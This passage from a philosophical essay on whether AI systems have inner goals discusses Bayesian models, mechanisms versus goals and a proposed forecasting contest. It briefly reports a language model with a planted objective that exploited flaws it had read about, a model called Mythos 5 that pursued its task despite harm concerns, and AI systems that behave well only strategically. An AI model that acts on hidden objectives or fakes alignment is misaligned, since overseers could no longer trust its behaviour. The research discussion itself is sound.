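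How much a success proves also depends on how common inner goals are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a medical test that detects every case of a disease but is also positive for one healthy person in ten. Suppose every system with an inner goal passes a test in new conditions, and so does one in ten of the others. If half of all systems have inner goals, a system that passes has about a 91 per cent chance of having one. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is about 9 per cent. Critics of Putnam's argument object that nobody has an independent way to find out what share of theories are true. AI researchers are in a better position because they can train and examine hundreds of networks, though they would first have to agree on what counts as an inner goal.

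*The No-Miracles Argument for Realism* objects that the realist's explanation of success is a kind that scientists themselves reject. A realist about goals can partly avoid this objection by naming a particular structure and predicting what will happen when somebody edits it. Philosophers called entity realists set a similar standard, believing in unobservable things to the extent that people can manipulate them to bring about other effects. The maze and Sokoban experiments partly met this standard, although it is less clear that any of their edits changed a goal.

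### When behaviour shifts without reward

Psychologists have a similar dispute about models that explain perception and movement by supposing that the brain assigns and updates probabilities. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, distinguish "black-box" uses of such models, which only relate inputs to outputs, from uses that make claims about the brain's mechanisms. Rescorla (2025), in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, defends realism about the probabilities, partly because of how people's responses shift when conditions change.

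In one experiment, people estimated distances while moving through virtual reality. Their estimates drifted towards the average distance in the experiment, although they received no feedback after a few practice trials. A realist can explain this by saying the participants had learned what distances to expect. Rescorla argues that an instrumentalist can describe the shift but has no principled explanation for it.

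Ned Block, who devised the conversation machine, replied that if a system can imitate the effects of having such expectations, it might also imitate the effects of changing them. His example is an experiment in which researchers divided each pea plant's roots between two pots. Both pots had the same average level of nutrients, but the level was steady in one and variable in the other. When the average was high, the plants grew more roots in the steady pot. When it was low, they grew more in the variable one. A rational gambler might do the same, but a plant has no nervous system with which to represent the odds.

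Rescorla answers that nobody has produced a detailed Bayesian model of root growth, so there is no predictive success to explain. This seems right, but Rescorla also concedes that training by reward can produce a system that imitates some kinds of Bayesian inference without carrying them out. Many AI agents learn from reward, so their success at tasks like those in training is weak evidence of inner goals. A more informative test would be to give a system new information without any new reward and see whether its behaviour changes as its supposed goal requires. The language model with a planted objective passed a test of this sort when it exploited flaws it had only read about.

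### Mechanisms without goals

Someone can believe that the causes inside a network are real and still doubt that any of them is a goal. This realism about mechanisms suits systems that run on many local heuristics, as Belrose and Pope expect most networks to do. The parcel robot, for example, might have one circuit that responds to red labels, another to the shape of a vial and another to a pharmacy's logo. A full account of these circuits and their interactions would explain everything the robot does, and "it wants to keep medicine cold" would be at best a rough summary.

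If this is how the robot works, its behaviour in new conditions should be patchy. It might refrigerate white-labelled vials because of their shape but leave white-labelled boxes on the shelf. If someone blocked its usual route, it would find another only if one of its heuristics covered the case. Editing a heuristic would change its behaviour in situations that activate it, and mostly not elsewhere. A competent robot that wanted to keep medicine cold would refrigerate both the vials and the boxes, and would look for another route if its usual one were blocked.

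When Li and colleagues tested the bracket networks on new strings, a small group judged them by the first symbol alone, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. These networks can't have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the unacceptable ones wrong and the networks were at least 99 per cent accurate. The researchers suspect that the rule was left over from an early stage of training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Someone watching them classify familiar strings would have had no hint of it. But most of the 270 networks leaned towards either the counting rule or the nesting rule, so behaviour doesn't always become patchy when the inputs are new.

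Forecasting from mechanisms can be much harder than forecasting from goals. Twenty heuristics that can each be active or inactive have more than a million combinations, and most of these may never occur in training. A mechanism's role can also change on new inputs. Li and colleagues identified sign-matching heads using familiar strings, and a quarter of those heads consistently picked out violations on new strings. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on familiar strings but had large effects on new ones. Someone who worked out what each part does on familiar inputs could therefore be wrong about what it does on new ones. Goal attributions have the same problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise describes detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.

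A list of mechanisms would be hardest to use for predicting a capable planner. Like Dennett's Martian, someone who knew only the mechanisms would have to calculate the planner's response to every obstacle. Knowing the planner's goal can help developers see what kind of harm to guard against before anyone has thought of how the planner might cause it. Predicting Mythos 5 may require knowing both its goals and its mechanisms. It persistently tried to finish its task, but its response to concerns about harm depended on when and in what form they came up.

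### A fair contest

Researchers could compare these approaches by asking people to forecast what a set of systems will do and then checking the results. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) designed a fairly similar contest, although it is about mathematics and not goals. Entrants receive an olympiad-level problem, a language model that can solve it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new numbers. They predict whether the model will still be right after the change, and they may use the model's weights, activations and outputs. The final test uses 30 secret problems and at least eight models, for about 240 cases. In early trials with one model, a probe of its activations was right 58 per cent of the time and a method based on the model's confidence was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

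A contest about goals would start with many systems whose training fits more than one goal, such as the maze agents that Brown and Young trained. Forecasters would predict what each system does in new conditions. Some would see only records of what it did in familiar conditions, while others would also see its activations from those runs, its training history, or both. No forecaster should have the weights, because anyone who had them could run the system in the new conditions and see what it did. Developers should run that test when they can, but it would not show whether the other evidence was informative.

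The forecasters should also use different methods. Some would have to name a goal and a set of beliefs and derive their forecasts from them. Others would have the same evidence but could use only mechanisms or statistics. Without this comparison, the contest might show that activations are useful but not whether interpreting them as goals helps.

Before the conditions changed, every forecaster would record a probability for each thing a system might do. The organisers would publish all the forecasts so nobody could pick out the lucky ones afterwards. They would try both mild and severe changes, and make sure the possible goals implied different actions in at least some of the new situations. If the contest included language models, these situations would have to look like ordinary use. Arghal and colleagues warn that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more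 capable, because behaving well may be useful to a system with bad objectives.

Štefánik and colleagues score entries by how often they are right, which would not suit a contest about probabilities. A forecaster who gave a harmful act a probability of 0.51 would score the same as one who gave it 0.99. A proper scoring rule instead gives forecasters the best average score when they report the probabilities they actually believe. One example is the Brier score. For a forecast f, it is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the event has a true probability of p, the average score is:

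p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

A forecaster can affect only (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p.

In the hospital example, someone who has seen only the robot's record forecasts 0.50 and gets an average score of 0.25. Someone who can also check for the colour pattern forecasts 0.86 if it is present and 0.14 if it is absent, for an average score of about 0.12. Someone who knew the robot's goal for certain would average about 0.05. Internal evidence therefore provides almost two thirds of the improvement that would come from knowing the goal.

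| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Forecasts from past behaviour are as good as any others, even after severe changes | Instrumentalism, with little need to look inside |
| Internal signs that do not cause the behaviour predict it as well as causes do | Instrumentalism, with internal structure as evidence |
| Internal evidence helps, but forecasters who use goals do no better than those who use mechanisms | Realism about mechanisms without realism about goals |
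| Forecasters who find a goal inside the system do best across unrelated changes, and editing it redirects the behaviour in all of them | Realism about goals, at least in its weakest form |
| Forecasts from the training history do best | The design stance, without favouring either view of goals |

The results could easily differ between kinds of system, so evidence for realism in maze agents would be little evidence about language models. Successful editing would support realism more strongly than slightly better prediction scores would. If a researcher changed one structure inside a robot, and the robot then pursued a new goal in every setting as skillfully as it had pursued the old one, it would be hard to argue that a collection of unrelated heuristics produced its behavior.

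Some philosophical disagreement would survive even that. An instrumentalist could agree that the structure exists and causes the behaviour, but hold that calling it a goal is correct only because doing so predicts and explains what the system does. Rescorla observes that people who are instrumentalists about Bayesian models of the mind are usually not instrumentalists about science in general. Instrumentalists about goals who believe in electrons because physics is so successful should likewise explain why they treat successful goal attributions differently. They might answer that an electron has a definite charge, while there may be no fact about whether a frog is aiming at flies or at black dots.

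The contest could not settle this because it scores only predictions. For the first hour, it could not even distinguish Aunt Bertha from Block's machine.
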